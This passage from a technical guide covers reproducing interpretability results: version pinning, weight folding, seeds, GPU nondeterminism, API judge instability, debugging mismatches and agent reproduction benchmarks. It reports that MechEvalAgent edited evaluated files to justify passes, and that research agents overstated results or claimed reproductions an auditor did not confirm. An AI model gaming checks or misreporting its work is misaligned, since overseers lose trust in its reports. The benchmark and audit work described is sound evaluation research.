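A repository often lists its libraries with no version or only a minimum one. The installer then downloads the newest releases it finds, along with any unlisted libraries they depend on. A lockfile records the exact version of every package, including these indirect dependencies, and usually a hash of each downloaded file, which the installer uses to reject files that have changed.

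If the authors left no lockfile, a tester can approximate one from the date of the paper. The package manager uv, for example, can ignore every release after a chosen date. This gives a reasonable guess, but the authors may have been using an installation that was already a year old, so any version numbers in the paper, the repository's issue tracker or saved logs should take precedence.

Some projects copy a library's code into their own repository instead of installing it. This fixes the code for one project, but Dong and Chen point out that such copies drift apart, so two users of their protocol could unknowingly run different checking programs. They recommend a packaged release with hash-pinned installation. Renamed libraries cause a similar problem in interpretability. Wang and colleagues built the IOI code on Easy-Transformer, which has since become TransformerLens. A tester who installs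 the current TransformerLens to run that code has changed the software considerably.

A lockfile for Python packages doesn't normally cover the operating system's libraries. A container image does, because it includes them along with Python and the installed packages. A tag such as "latest" can later point to a different image, so the tester pins the image by its digest, a SHA-256 hash of a list of the image's parts and their hashes. Rebuilding the image from its recipe instead may bring in newer packages. The GPU driver is on the host machine, outside the container, so the tester has to record it separately.

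### Model weights and tokenizers

Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes the function from_pretrained, which downloads a model's weights and configuration from the Hub. Each model there is a Git repository, and the function takes the newest commit on the main branch unless the user specifies otherwise. It uses files in the safetensors format if the repository has them. An owner who uploads corrected weights, or adds a safetensors file to an older model, can therefore change which file a tester loads.

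The function's "revision" option accepts a branch, a tag or a commit hash. The hash is the safest choice, for the same reasons as with code. The tester has to pass the hash again when loading the tokenizer, because that is a separate call with its own default.

A model's name is not enough to identify the weights behind a published result. For example, the research group EleutherAI retrained its Pythia models in 2023 to remove inconsistencies in the training settings, and kept the earlier weights under names ending in "v0". Results reported for a Pythia model in early 2023 may come from the weights that now have "v0" in their name.

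Pythia also comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to the TransformerLens documentation page *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*, users can select a checkpoint by its position in a list or by its value, such as the training step. The value identifies a checkpoint more reliably because the same position can refer to different training steps. Position 0 is step 0, an untrained network, for the retrained Pythia models, but step 1,000, a partly trained network, in TransformerLens' list for the earlier models.

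Tokenizer settings can also change a result without changing the visible prompt. GPT-2's tokenizer assigns different tokens to "Mary" with and without a preceding space, so a script with a misplaced space may look up the wrong logit. TransformerLens' older loader adds a beginning-of-text token to each prompt by default, but Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer does not. The extra token shifts every position by one and gives attention heads another token to attend to. The easiest check is to save the token IDs for a few prompts and compare them with the authors'.

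### Libraries that rewrite the weights

Even with the correct weight files, a tester may analyze different weight values from those used in the paper, because loaders can process the weights differently. TransformerLens, a widely used library for inspecting and altering a model's activations, has two loaders. The older one, HookedTransformer, folds and centers the weights by default. The newer one, TransformerBridge, is recommended in version 3 and by default keeps the weights as Hugging Face supplies them. Calling enable_compatibility_mode() makes the newer loader reproduce the older loader's values.

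Folding, which the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* describes, removes the adjustable part of an operation called LayerNorm. LayerNorm takes a list of activations, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. Call the result x. It then multiplies x element by element by learned weights w and adds learned biases b. The next layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds its own biases c. Together these steps give

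(x ⊙ w + b)W + c = x(diag(w)W) + (bW + c)

where ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication and diag(w) is a matrix with w on its diagonal. The library can store diag(w)W as the new weights and bW + c as the new biases, then leave out w and b. The layer's output stays the same apart from rounding, but any analysis that reads the weights directly will see a different matrix.

Centering the final layer subtracts the average logit from every logit. This doesn't change probabilities or logit differences, so it doesn't affect the IOI paper's main measure. It would change a score based on the logit of "Mary" alone.

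Ablation needs more care. The older loader also moves constant biases out of the attention heads and into a shared term that the layer adds after combining them. Suppose that one number in a head's activation is 2.3 on some prompt, of which 2.0 is a constant bias, and that its average over the reference prompts is 2.1 (all invented). The effect of ablating the head depends on where the library stores the 2.0:

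| Ablation | Change with the bias in the head | Change with the bias moved out |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with zero | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| Replace with the average | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Mean ablation gives the same result either way because the constant is in both the activation and its average. Zero ablation removes the constant in one setup and leaves it in the other, although the two models behave identically before the ablation. A tester who checks only the unablated model's logit difference won't notice the problem, but would if they also matched at least one ablated score.

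### Prompts and seeds

Datasets on the Hub have revisions too, and owners sometimes correct or remove rows. Many interpretability experiments, including the IOI experiment, instead generate prompts from templates, and those prompts depend on a random seed. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have their own random-number generator, and a script may use all three. A seed fixes the sequence of numbers only for a given generator. Adding one random draw near the start of a script can change every later draw from that generator.

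Even with a fixed random seed, Python can by default go through a set of strings in a different order each time a program starts. A script that turns a set of names into a list and picks the fifth name can therefore pick a different one on each run, unless the user fixes the environment variable PYTHONHASHSEED or sorts the list first.

Library versions also matter. NumPy's developers don't promise that their newer random number generator will return the same sequence in every release. PyTorch's developers warn that results may differ between releases, between platforms, and between a CPU and a GPU, even with identical seeds. The safest approach is for the authors to save the prompts themselves and publish the file's hash. The seed then only has to control the remaining randomness.

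Speck and Shepard needed this kind of check because their experiment depended on a single row of training data. They replaced one of the 256 rows in a batch with a text containing a 194-token passage, and each run checked the passage against a recorded hash. The hash didn't cover the rest of the 1,024-token row, so they checked that by reloading the weights saved just before the replacement and recalculating the model's loss (its prediction error) on every token. In all 24 affected runs, the losses matched those recorded during training to within 0.0000043.

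### Precision and the order of addition

Computers store most model activations as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The usual 32-bit format has 24 significant binary digits. Around 10^8, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds back to 10^8. The order of addition then affects the answer:

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0

(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

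In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 1. Rounding errors inside a neural network are usually much smaller relative to the result, but they have the same cause.

The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in large models, keeps so few digits that numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart. If the logits for "Mary" and "John" are both near −100, their difference can only be a multiple of 0.5, so no single prompt could give the IOI paper's 3.56. A loading option that centers the logits doesn't change their difference in exact arithmetic, but it can make the computed difference more precise by bringing the logits closer to zero, where bfloat16 has finer steps.

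A library update can also change numerical precision. PyTorch versions 1.7 to 1.11 allowed recent NVIDIA GPUs to multiply 32-bit matrices in a faster mode called TF32, which keeps about 10 binary digits after the leading 1 instead of 23. Version 1.12 turned this mode off by default. Code that doesn't set the precision can therefore produce slightly different activations on the same GPU after the update. Explicitly turning TF32 on or off removes this source of variation.

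The order of additions is harder to control. A layer in GPT-2 small computes each output by multiplying 768 pairs of numbers and adding the products. A GPU splits long sums among many threads and then combines the partial sums. The split depends on the GPU model, the software library and the size of the matrices, which depends on how many prompts the tester runs at once. A different split changes the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. In some operations the threads also add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order can vary between two runs on the same machine.

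PyTorch's torch.use_deterministic_algorithms setting selects repeatable versions of operations where they exist and otherwise raises an error. Some operations on NVIDIA GPUs also need an environment variable to be set. With these settings, a tester can usually get identical results from repeated runs on one machine with the same inputs and batch sizes. Results may still differ on another GPU model, because it may add numbers in a different order.

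A rounding difference in the seventh digit would change a printed faithfulness score of 0.87 only if the unrounded value were extremely close to a rounding boundary. It matters more if the analysis involves a discrete choice, such as keeping the 20 highest-scoring components when the 20th and 21st are nearly tied. Small differences can also grow during training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

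### Two reruns on different GPUs

Speck and Shepard reproduced some of their own published results almost exactly on a different GPU. They measure the loss barrier between two trained models by mixing the two sets of weights in varying proportions and finding how far the mixture's loss rises above a straight line between the two models' losses. They first calculated eight of these barriers on an NVIDIA A100, then recomputed them on an RTX A6000 with the same version of PyTorch, built for a different release of NVIDIA's CUDA software. The barriers averaged about 0.12, and none changed by more than 0.000000014. The distances between the models' weights were identical.

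This was a recalculation from saved weights, so it doesn't show that retraining on the other GPU would give the same models. For each of eight seeds, Speck and Shepard compared four training runs spread over two machines and found bit-identical weights after 199 steps. But they don't say which GPUs those machines had, so both may have had the same kind.

The runs after step 199 show how much training can magnify a small change. The replaced row was the only deliberate difference between each altered run and the unaltered run paired with it. In one group of eight pairs, the average distance between the two models' weights was 1.38 after 50 steps and 237 by the end of training. Over all 24 pairs, the final distance was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. The loss barrier was only 3% of the barrier between seeds, so by that measure the two models stayed much closer than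 their weights suggest. Replacing a row disturbs a model far more than a rounding error does, but a tester who retrains a model should still expect its weights to be harder to match than its performance.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found much worse agreement. They study interventions on a model's activations that produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never uses on ordinary prompts. To know when this happens, they planted artificial pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. They then tested how well several detectors could identify the successful interventions that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success that depends on a planted pathway above one that does not. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

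They reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code, settings and seed on an NVIDIA H20 instead of the original consumer GPU:

| Detector | Original GPU (AUROC) | H20 (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1, from earlier work | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Mahalanobis distance from ordinary activations | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Distance from ordinary activations in later layers | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Limiting later neurons to their ordinary range | 0.86 | 0.76 |

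Algorithm 1 performed about as well as the two distance measures on the original GPU, but no better than guessing on the H20. The set of interventions had changed too. On the original GPU, 246 of 1,024 successes (24%) depended on the planted pathway, compared with 66 of 853 (8%) on the H20. By a standard approximation, the sampling errors for Algorithm 1's two scores are about 0.02 and 0.04, too small to account for a fall of 0.21. However, the approximation treats the interventions as independent, and many of them share a trained direction.

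Liu and Chen attribute the changes to two steps that can magnify rounding differences. One is distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the model's activations until altering it changes the model's answer. The other is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions along which activations vary. When two directions have almost equal variation, a small error can change which directions SVD returns. The main directions lie along the axes for the matrix with rows (1 + ε, 0) and (0, 1), but at 45 degrees to them for the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1), however small ε is. An error of one part in ten million can therefore rotate these directions by 45 degrees. Liu and Chen use directions of this kind to construct the planted pathways, so the two GPUs may have run the experiment with different pathways despite sharing a seed.

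The GPU may not be the only cause. Liu and Chen's appendix lists the PyTorch, CUDA and TransformerLens versions for the H20 machine but not for the original one, and they reran only one configuration. Still, a tester who tried to match that configuration's 0.72 on an H20 could fail even with a faithful setup. The paper reports results only as averages over many configurations, and those averages are better reference values. For a single configuration, the tolerance has to allow for variation between GPUs, unless Liu and Chen have saved the trained directions and planted pathways. With those files, a tester could skip the unstable steps and compare the detectors on the same interventions.

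### Models behind an API

Researchers sometimes use a commercial model in an interpretability experiment, for example to judge whether a written description fits a sparse-autoencoder feature. They reach the model through an API, a service that accepts requests over the internet, and can't pin its weights, software or hardware. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether such models return the same judgements to the same request.

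They had planned to use a model to judge partial solutions to arithmetic problems, and had set reliability requirements in advance. The model did not meet them in either of two separate campaigns. In the first, they asked it for the probability that each of four solutions was correct, and repeated some requests within the same session. They required a median rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the original and repeated rankings, and got 0.40. In the second, they sent 100 requests for a ranking of ten candidates, then resent them byte for byte at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. Every request had succeeded, and the model name and other recorded metadata had not changed.

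A follow-up experiment by Zhu and Zhang provided evidence against an overnight model update as the cause of the disagreement. They repeated the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days. A second round over five more days gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Changing the provider didn't solve the problem, as the median same-day agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%.

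Some providers return a "system fingerprint" that is supposed to identify the configuration behind a response. OpenAI returned 19 fingerprints in one day of testing, and responses with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often than those with different ones (85.4% against 88.4%). DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, yet only 87.9% of its rankings matched. A constant fingerprint therefore doesn't guarantee constant output, but recording it is still worthwhile because a change may help explain a discrepancy.

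The order of additions is again a likely cause. A provider processes requests from many users together, and the size of each batch can affect how the GPU divides its sums. Zhu and Zhang tested this on a model they hosted themselves, with hashed weights, a pinned container and software designed to give the same results for any batch size. With no other traffic, 98.7% of well-formed rankings matched. When they added eight simultaneous streams of requests, agreement fell to 89.3%, similar to the level at the commercial services. The added traffic was enough to cause the instability on this system, but the experiment can't show that traffic caused it at the commercial providers. Zhu and Zhang also could not record the GPU driver version, which the container did not fix.

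The failure rates depend heavily on what the researchers asked for. A ranking of ten items counts as changed if any two items swap places. In the replay where only 78% of full rankings matched, the top choice matched in 95% of cases and the order of individual pairs in 98.6%. In the first campaign, the probabilities were quite stable, with a median change of 0.007, but the smallest gap between two solutions in a group was typically less than a billionth, so the rankings mostly reflected noise. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks created close to a worst case, so a judge that answers a clear yes-or-no question may well be more consistent.

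They recommend running a small pilot to measure this variation before setting a pass mark, and estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their requests would have shown that both requirements were unreachable. Researchers can also combine several responses into one. In a simulation based on the measured disagreement, two combined rankings matched exactly 94% of the time when each was made from three responses, and 99.9% of the time with nine. Researchers have to set the number of responses and the method of combining them in advance, since they could otherwise keep asking until the answers agreed.

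If a published result used an API model, the authors can help testers most by releasing the full set of requests and responses. A tester can then reproduce every later calculation from the saved responses and treat new calls to the model as a separate test. Zhu and Zhang also advise recording the model name returned in each response, because the same general name in a request can later refer to a newer version.

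## When the released code does not return the published number

Pinning every version makes a run repeatable, but the result can still differ from the published number. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) tried to reproduce eight natural language processing papers from released code and data, and their success rate was 25%, according to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024). A tester who doesn't get the published number has to find out why before perturbing anything, and the search is quicker if it starts with the easiest checks.

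### Finding the step that differs

An interpretability score comes out of a chain of calculations. The code splits prompts into tokens, runs the model, saves activations, ablates components, scores each prompt and averages the scores. If the final numbers differ, the tester's chain must have departed from the authors' at some step. These checks locate it, in order of cost:

1. Confirm the versions. The running program should print its commit, library versions, model revision and settings, so that the tester can compare them with the authors' records.
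2. Put the authors' stored outputs through their own analysis code.
3. Compare intermediate quantities for one or two prompts: token IDs, the unablated model's logits, saved activations and per-prompt scores.
4. Bisect between the last step that agrees and the first that does not.
5. Ask the authors.

Running the analysis code on the stored outputs often takes seconds and needs no GPU. If this gives the published number, the analysis code works on the tester's machine and the fault is in an earlier step. If it doesn't, either the analysis code is at fault or the stored outputs came from a different version of the experiment.

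In the third check, token IDs must match exactly, and the other quantities should agree up to rounding. Single prompts are more useful here than averages because errors can cancel out when averaged.

Bisecting means checking the middle of the remaining chain and discarding the half that can't contain the fault. If the fault could be at any of 16 steps, four comparisons are enough to find it. The method assumes that a difference persists through the later steps once it appears, and it finds only one fault at a time. It also works on software versions. If the code reproduces the published number under an old release of a library but not under a new one, the tester can try the release halfway between them and keep halving the range, which finds the responsible release among 60 in six runs. The git bisect command does this for commits.

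Few repositories store every intermediate quantity, but a tester can instead compare the code's output with GPT-2 logits computed separately using Hugging Face's library, or with the secondary figures in the paper.

Asking the authors comes last because it takes up their time and the tester may wait weeks for a reply. They can answer more easily if the question gives one prompt, the first quantity that differs and the versions in use. Finding the step where the results diverge before asking also makes the tester less likely to blame the authors for the tester's own mistake. At a hackathon on papers from ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that some authors confirmed the problems participants found and began corrections, but reviewers disproved some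 of the other claims to have falsified a result.

### An illustration with one wrong token

Wang and colleagues published a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on the IOI prompts. In a hypothetical reproduction, a tester gets 2.20. The commit and the weights match the authors' records. The repository names one library without a version, so the tester installed a release from around the paper's date, and that choice may still explain the difference.

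The repository includes the authors' score for each prompt. Averaging these scores gives 3.56, which matches the paper's figure, so the averaging code works. The tester then checks one prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its token IDs match the authors', but its score is 2.60 instead of 3.90, so the fault must lie between the token IDs and the score.

The tester checks an intermediate result, the model's full list of logits for the next token. The authors didn't store this list, so the tester recomputes it with Hugging Face's copy of GPT-2 and gets the same values as the released code. The model is therefore running correctly, which leaves only the step that selects the two names' logits and subtracts them. The tester prints the token IDs used in this step and finds that they are for "Mary" and "John" without a preceding space. After "to", the normal continuation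 is the token that includes the space. The authors' script is written to have the library add the space, but the installed version doesn't add it.

The code ran without crashing, and the result looked plausible. The tokens for "Mary" with and without a leading space tend to have related logits, so the model still gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but by a smaller margin. Comparing probabilities with the paper could have pointed to the error sooner. Wang and colleagues report a mean probability of 49% for the correct name, while the tester's tokens would have had a probability near zero, since GPT-2 rarely predicts a word without a leading space at that point.

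Installing an earlier release brings the result back to 3.56. The correction is justified because the authors' script explicitly asks for the space.

### Causes of a mismatch

Most mismatches have one of five causes:

| Cause | Usual sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | An error message or a missing file | Run a clean copy of the repository |
| Paper and code that differ | A stable result that is not the published one | Compare the evaluation function with the paper's formula |
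| Missing setting | A result that depends on an option the paper never mentions | Search configuration files, logs and the issue tracker |
| Changed dependency | A result that varies with the library release | Bisect the releases |
| Error by the tester | A match from the authors' untouched script but not from the tester's | Run both on one prompt |

A missing setting and a changed library default may produce exactly the same wrong number, so the number alone may not identify the cause. An error by the tester can also produce a match with the published result. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. One reproduction seemed to recover all five published induction heads in GPT-2 small, but its scoring formula was off by one position. Comparing the heads' scores is more likely to expose such a mistake than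 comparing only the list of top heads.

### Paper and code that differ

In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) assembled 635 discrepancies between papers and code to test whether language models can find them. They count a mismatch only if the code does not faithfully carry out the method in the paper, and they distinguish three types. In a "difference", the paper and the code handle the same step differently, for example by normalising a vector with different formulas. In a "paper omission", the code includes an important step that the paper leaves out. In a "code omission", the paper describes a step that the code lacks. They exclude ordinary bugs, routine engineering details, and default settings that a user can change to the paper's values.

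One of their examples is a network layer that multiplies its input by one learned quantity and adds another. The code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, which the paper's formula does not do. The code would run without errors, and a reader of the paper would have no reason to suspect the restriction.

Of the 635 discrepancies, 92 are real. Baumgärtner and Gurevych started with 10,636 GitHub issues and 171 reports, each on an attempt to reproduce one paper. Language models picked out 364 candidates, and manual review reduced these to 124. Two stronger models then checked each case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled any disagreements, which left 92 cases from 72 papers. Some of the repositories are other people's reimplementations, not the original code. The researchers created the other 543 discrepancies by having GPT-5 alter the code of 204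 papers from several sciences so that it no longer matched the text.

Of the real cases, 55% were differences. The share was higher among cases from GitHub (71%), while half of those from reproduction reports were paper omissions. The parts most often affected were the core algorithm (25%) and the loss function (24%).

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The two best, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones, or 43 of 92. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the synthetic ones, but it had an advantage because it had written them. Details missing from the paper were the hardest discrepancies to detect. Code always contains details that a paper can reasonably leave out, so a model has to judge which omissions matter. When the paper does describe a step, the model can check it against the code.

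The models' lists were more accurate than complete. For 20 papers, the researchers checked by hand the reported discrepancies that were not in their dataset, and 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were real. Adding the significant ones brought the total for those papers to 129. Each of the three models tested found between 41% and 56% of these 129 discrepancies, and the true share may be lower because the total omits any that nobody noticed. A tester can therefore use a model's list as leads to check, but an empty list is weak evidence that the paper and the code agree.

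If the released code differs from the method described in the paper, a tester can run the analysis both ways. If only the code returns the published number, the paper misdescribes the method. If only the described method returns it, the authors may have changed the code after publication. If both return it, the discrepancy doesn't affect this result, and if neither does, the tester has to look for another cause. Baumgärtner and Gurevych warn against taking a discrepancy as a sign of negligence, because authors often simplify a description for readability, and the person who writes the paper may not be the one who writes the code.

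### What an evaluator finds by running the code

Reading cannot reveal every fault. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues measured how much an evaluator gains by running the code. They built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads a project's plan and code, runs the code and fills in a checklist, and tried it on 30 interpretability projects. Ten were repositories from published research. An AI research agent produced the other 20, ten on open-ended questions and ten as replications of known findings:

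| Replication task | Behaviour to explain |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Completing a sentence with the right name |
| Acronyms | Predicting the letters "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer" |
| Greater-than | Continuing "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year |
| Docstrings | Predicting a function's argument names in its documentation |
| Gendered pronouns | Choosing a pronoun that fits the person |
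| Copy suppression | Lowering the score of tokens that have already appeared |
| Induction | Predicting B after the sequence A, B, ..., A |
| Modular addition | Computing the remainder of a + b after division by p |
| Balanced brackets | Deciding whether every bracket has a partner |
| Max-of-K | Finding the largest number in a list |

In these ten tasks, the research agent wrote new code from a goal, a hypothesis and some suggested methods, so a failure is a fault in the agent's project, not the original paper. Only the ten published repositories test code that researchers released.

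The checklist has 23 items in six groups:

| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Consistency (5 items) | Conclusions match the recorded results; the code carries out the plan; effects are not trivially small; the project justifies its choices and reports uncertainty |
| Instruction following (4) | Goal and method match the instructions; tests confirm the supposed function of each circuit component |
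| Execution quality (4) | Each block of code runs, computes what the project describes, serves the goal and does not repeat another block |
| Replication quality (4) | Another agent can rebuild the experiment and its environment; results are stable; any demonstration works without hidden material |
| Agreement with the original (3) | New results fall within 5% of the old ones and support the same conclusions, with no unsupported additions |
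| Generalizability (3) | The finding holds for an example from a new model and one from new data; a new method works on a similar task |

MechEvalAgent reruns each experiment in a fresh session without access to the original report, so it can't copy the expected result. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results. Bai's team ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as passed only if it passed all three times.

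Three co-authors judged the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project, and MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of judgements. Agreement averaged about 45% for two restricted evaluators, one that read only the final report and one that read the whole repository but couldn't run it. Both tended to mark too many items as failed, especially those that depend on execution, so an evaluator that can't run the code raises false alarms as well as missing real faults.

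The full MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that the human judges had noted, plus 51 that they had missed. In the acronym project, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 in all three runs, outside the 5% tolerance. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. MechEvalAgent followed the written instructions and used the full dataset. The human judge did not notice the report's omission. The new correlation was higher, but the mismatch still showed that the reported figure came from a different calculation.

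In another project, a human judge criticised the research agent for switching to GPT-2 medium without explanation. MechEvalAgent found a line of code that switches models only if the first one fails to load. The published repositories had simpler problems. One lacked the code for its probes and its tests of robustness to attack, although the paper reports results from both. Another had a notebook that would not open because the file was missing closing braces.

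Bai and colleagues report that over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but this does not mean that 90% of the results were irreproducible. The figure includes errors that the research agent fixed in its next block of code. It also includes repeated code, although MechEvalAgent and the human judges agreed on that item only 30–40% of the time.

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes tried to justify a pass by editing the files it was evaluating, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its file access and monitored the files through version control. Human testers can also make the released code read-only so that an accidental edit doesn't become part of the baseline run.

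### RECLAIM and its success rates

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. For each paper, they chose the experiment needing the fewest resources that still supports the central claim, and fixed the published value and the criterion for a match before any agent ran. For one paper on adapting models that handle both images and text, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent receives the paper, whatever its authors released and the target value, but has to work out the experiment's configuration from the paper.

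The papers fall into three tiers. "Run" papers come with code, data and trained weights. "Retrain" papers lack the weights, so the agent has to train the model, and "Reimplement" papers lack the code. The agent can use up to 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, depending on how much compute the experiment is estimated to need.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, audits each run and scores it from 0 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a reproduction. It treats the claims in the agent's report as unverified and traces every number to the command that produced it. It can recompute a metric from saved outputs, but does not repeat the experiment. A serious violation, such as copying the number from the paper, sets the score to 0. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores. The auditor's F1 against their verdicts was 0.82, where F1 combines precision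 and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Each agent had one attempt at each paper:

| Agent | Run | Retrain | Reimplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |

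Overall, the agents reproduced 73 of 400 results. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so these rates are not an upper limit for current agents. They note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning released code, but that test includes only papers already known to reproduce.

Computing time was rarely the obstacle, since unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. In 76 runs, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. In 63, it rewrote the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. In another 38, it measured the wrong released artifact, such as the wrong model. For seven papers, a setting in the released model description or configuration file differed from the one in the paper.

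Agents ran the authors' main script in at least 58 of the 73 successes, compared with 160 of the 299 failures. When successful agents had to rebuild a component, they first checked it against some quantity in the paper. A human tester would make the same comparison of intermediate quantities.

### Agent failures as evidence about a paper

A failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper if the tester often fails to reproduce correct results. Suppose that 90% of published numbers are correct, and that an agent reproduces 41% of correct numbers and no incorrect ones. The 41% comes from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results in the Run tier, and the other figures are invented. After one failed attempt, the probability that the number is correct falls only from 90% to 84%. If the agent could reproduce 95% of correct numbers, the same failure would lower the probability to 31%.

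The RECLAIM results show that agents can fail on reproducible papers. In the Run tier, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on 14 papers and MiniMax-M2.7 on three, so MiniMax-M2.7 failed on at least 11 papers that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced from the same materials. Some of MiniMax-M2.7's failures happened because software packages had no prebuilt version for the test machines' processors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had similar problems and, on one paper, built the missing package from source.

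Even the 76 faithful runs that missed their targets don't show that the papers are wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions on the same machines, so they can't separate the agents' errors from variation between seeds and hardware. Abid reports that independent teams at the ICML hackathon reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In many of those cases, at least one team must have made a mistake or tested something different.

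The failed IOI replication in *The Story is Not the Science* was clearly the research agent's fault. The agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning it slightly favoured the wrong name on average, whereas Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87%. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence strongly supported its hypothesis. The low score is no reason to doubt the published circuit, because the agent had used its own method and found a different circuit.

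An agent's failure is more informative when it exposes a fault anyone can check, such as a missing script or a notebook that will not open. A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure, if the agent produced the number itself. The agents' own verdicts are unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27.

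### Repairing the released code

When released code crashes, a tester can report the crash or repair the code and carry on. Mahale (2026) chose to report a crash in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a multiverse analysis of the IOI task in GPT-2 small that uses the software library Miller and colleagues released. One of the choices the analysis varies is the discovery objective, the quantity the library uses to judge which connections matter. One of the seven objectives failed in all 220 of its cells, each of which is one combination of settings for finding a circuit. The library stopped with an error while calculating the mean squared error, the average squared distance between outputs and targets, because the targets were stored as integers.

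Mahale hashed the sorted list of failed cells to confirm that it contained exactly those 220. The failures reduced the planned 1,540 cells to 1,320, and Mahale reported the loss with the results. Mahale did not repair the library because the library itself was under test.

This choice fits the study's question of how much competent analysts' conclusions would vary if they used the same tool with different settings. An analyst who picks the seventh objective gets an error, and a repaired library would be a tool other analysts don't have. The right repair is also unclear. Converting the integers to decimals might stop the error, but if the integers are token IDs, the distance to them is meaningless because the IDs are arbitrary labels. A repair would then need a different target, and choosing one would amount to designing a new objective. Without a published score for the old objective, Mahale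 could not have checked whether the repair did what the library's developers intended.

The drawback is that the study can't show how the seventh objective would have behaved if it had worked, which matters to readers interested in the method rather than this particular library. To serve both kinds of reader, the tester can first report what the unmodified code does, then make the repair in its own commit and report the new result beside the old one.

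If the unmodified code runs but returns the wrong number, the earlier identity gains a term. Let B′ be the result after the repair and before any perturbation. Then

P − R = (P − B′) + (B′ − B) + (B − R)

Suppose the published score is R = 0.87, the released code returns B = 0.65, the repaired code returns B′ = 0.87, and the perturbed run returns P = 0.84 (all but R are invented). The repair raised the score by 0.22, which closed the gap between B and R, and the perturbation then lowered it by 0.03. Reporting only R and P would hide the fact that the released code does not return the published number. If the released code crashes, B does not exist, so the original gap and the effect of the repair can't be measured separately, and only their sum, B′ − R, can be reported.

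Some repairs need more evidence than others. Langezaal and colleagues corrected an import and swapped function arguments. Correcting an import normally can't change a score, but swapping arguments can, so a tester should confirm the right order from the function's definition. In RECLAIM, successful agents disclosed their patches and showed that the calculation under test had not changed. When one paper's scoring program ran out of memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote it and checked the new version against the original. On another paper, it replaced a package with one it had not validated, and the auditor disqualified the run.

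If the repaired code returns the reference value, the tester can start the robustness tests from that code, publish the patch and send it to the authors. Otherwise the tester keeps looking for causes, because even a well-justified repair may have fixed only one of several faults.

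## Changing the analysis once the baseline matches

The simplest robustness test changes only one factor in the matched setup and scores the same examples with and without the change. The tester then reports the average difference with an uncertainty interval.

### Scoring the same examples twice

The IOI logit difference has an estimated standard deviation of about 1.45 across prompts, as calculated earlier, so two separate samples of prompts can have different averages even if the perturbation does nothing. Scoring the same prompts in both conditions removes most of this variation.

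Let b be a prompt's score in the baseline run, p its score after the perturbation, and d = p − b. The estimated effect is the mean of d over all n prompts, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If the scores have standard deviation σ in both conditions and correlation ρ between them, then

SD(d) = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

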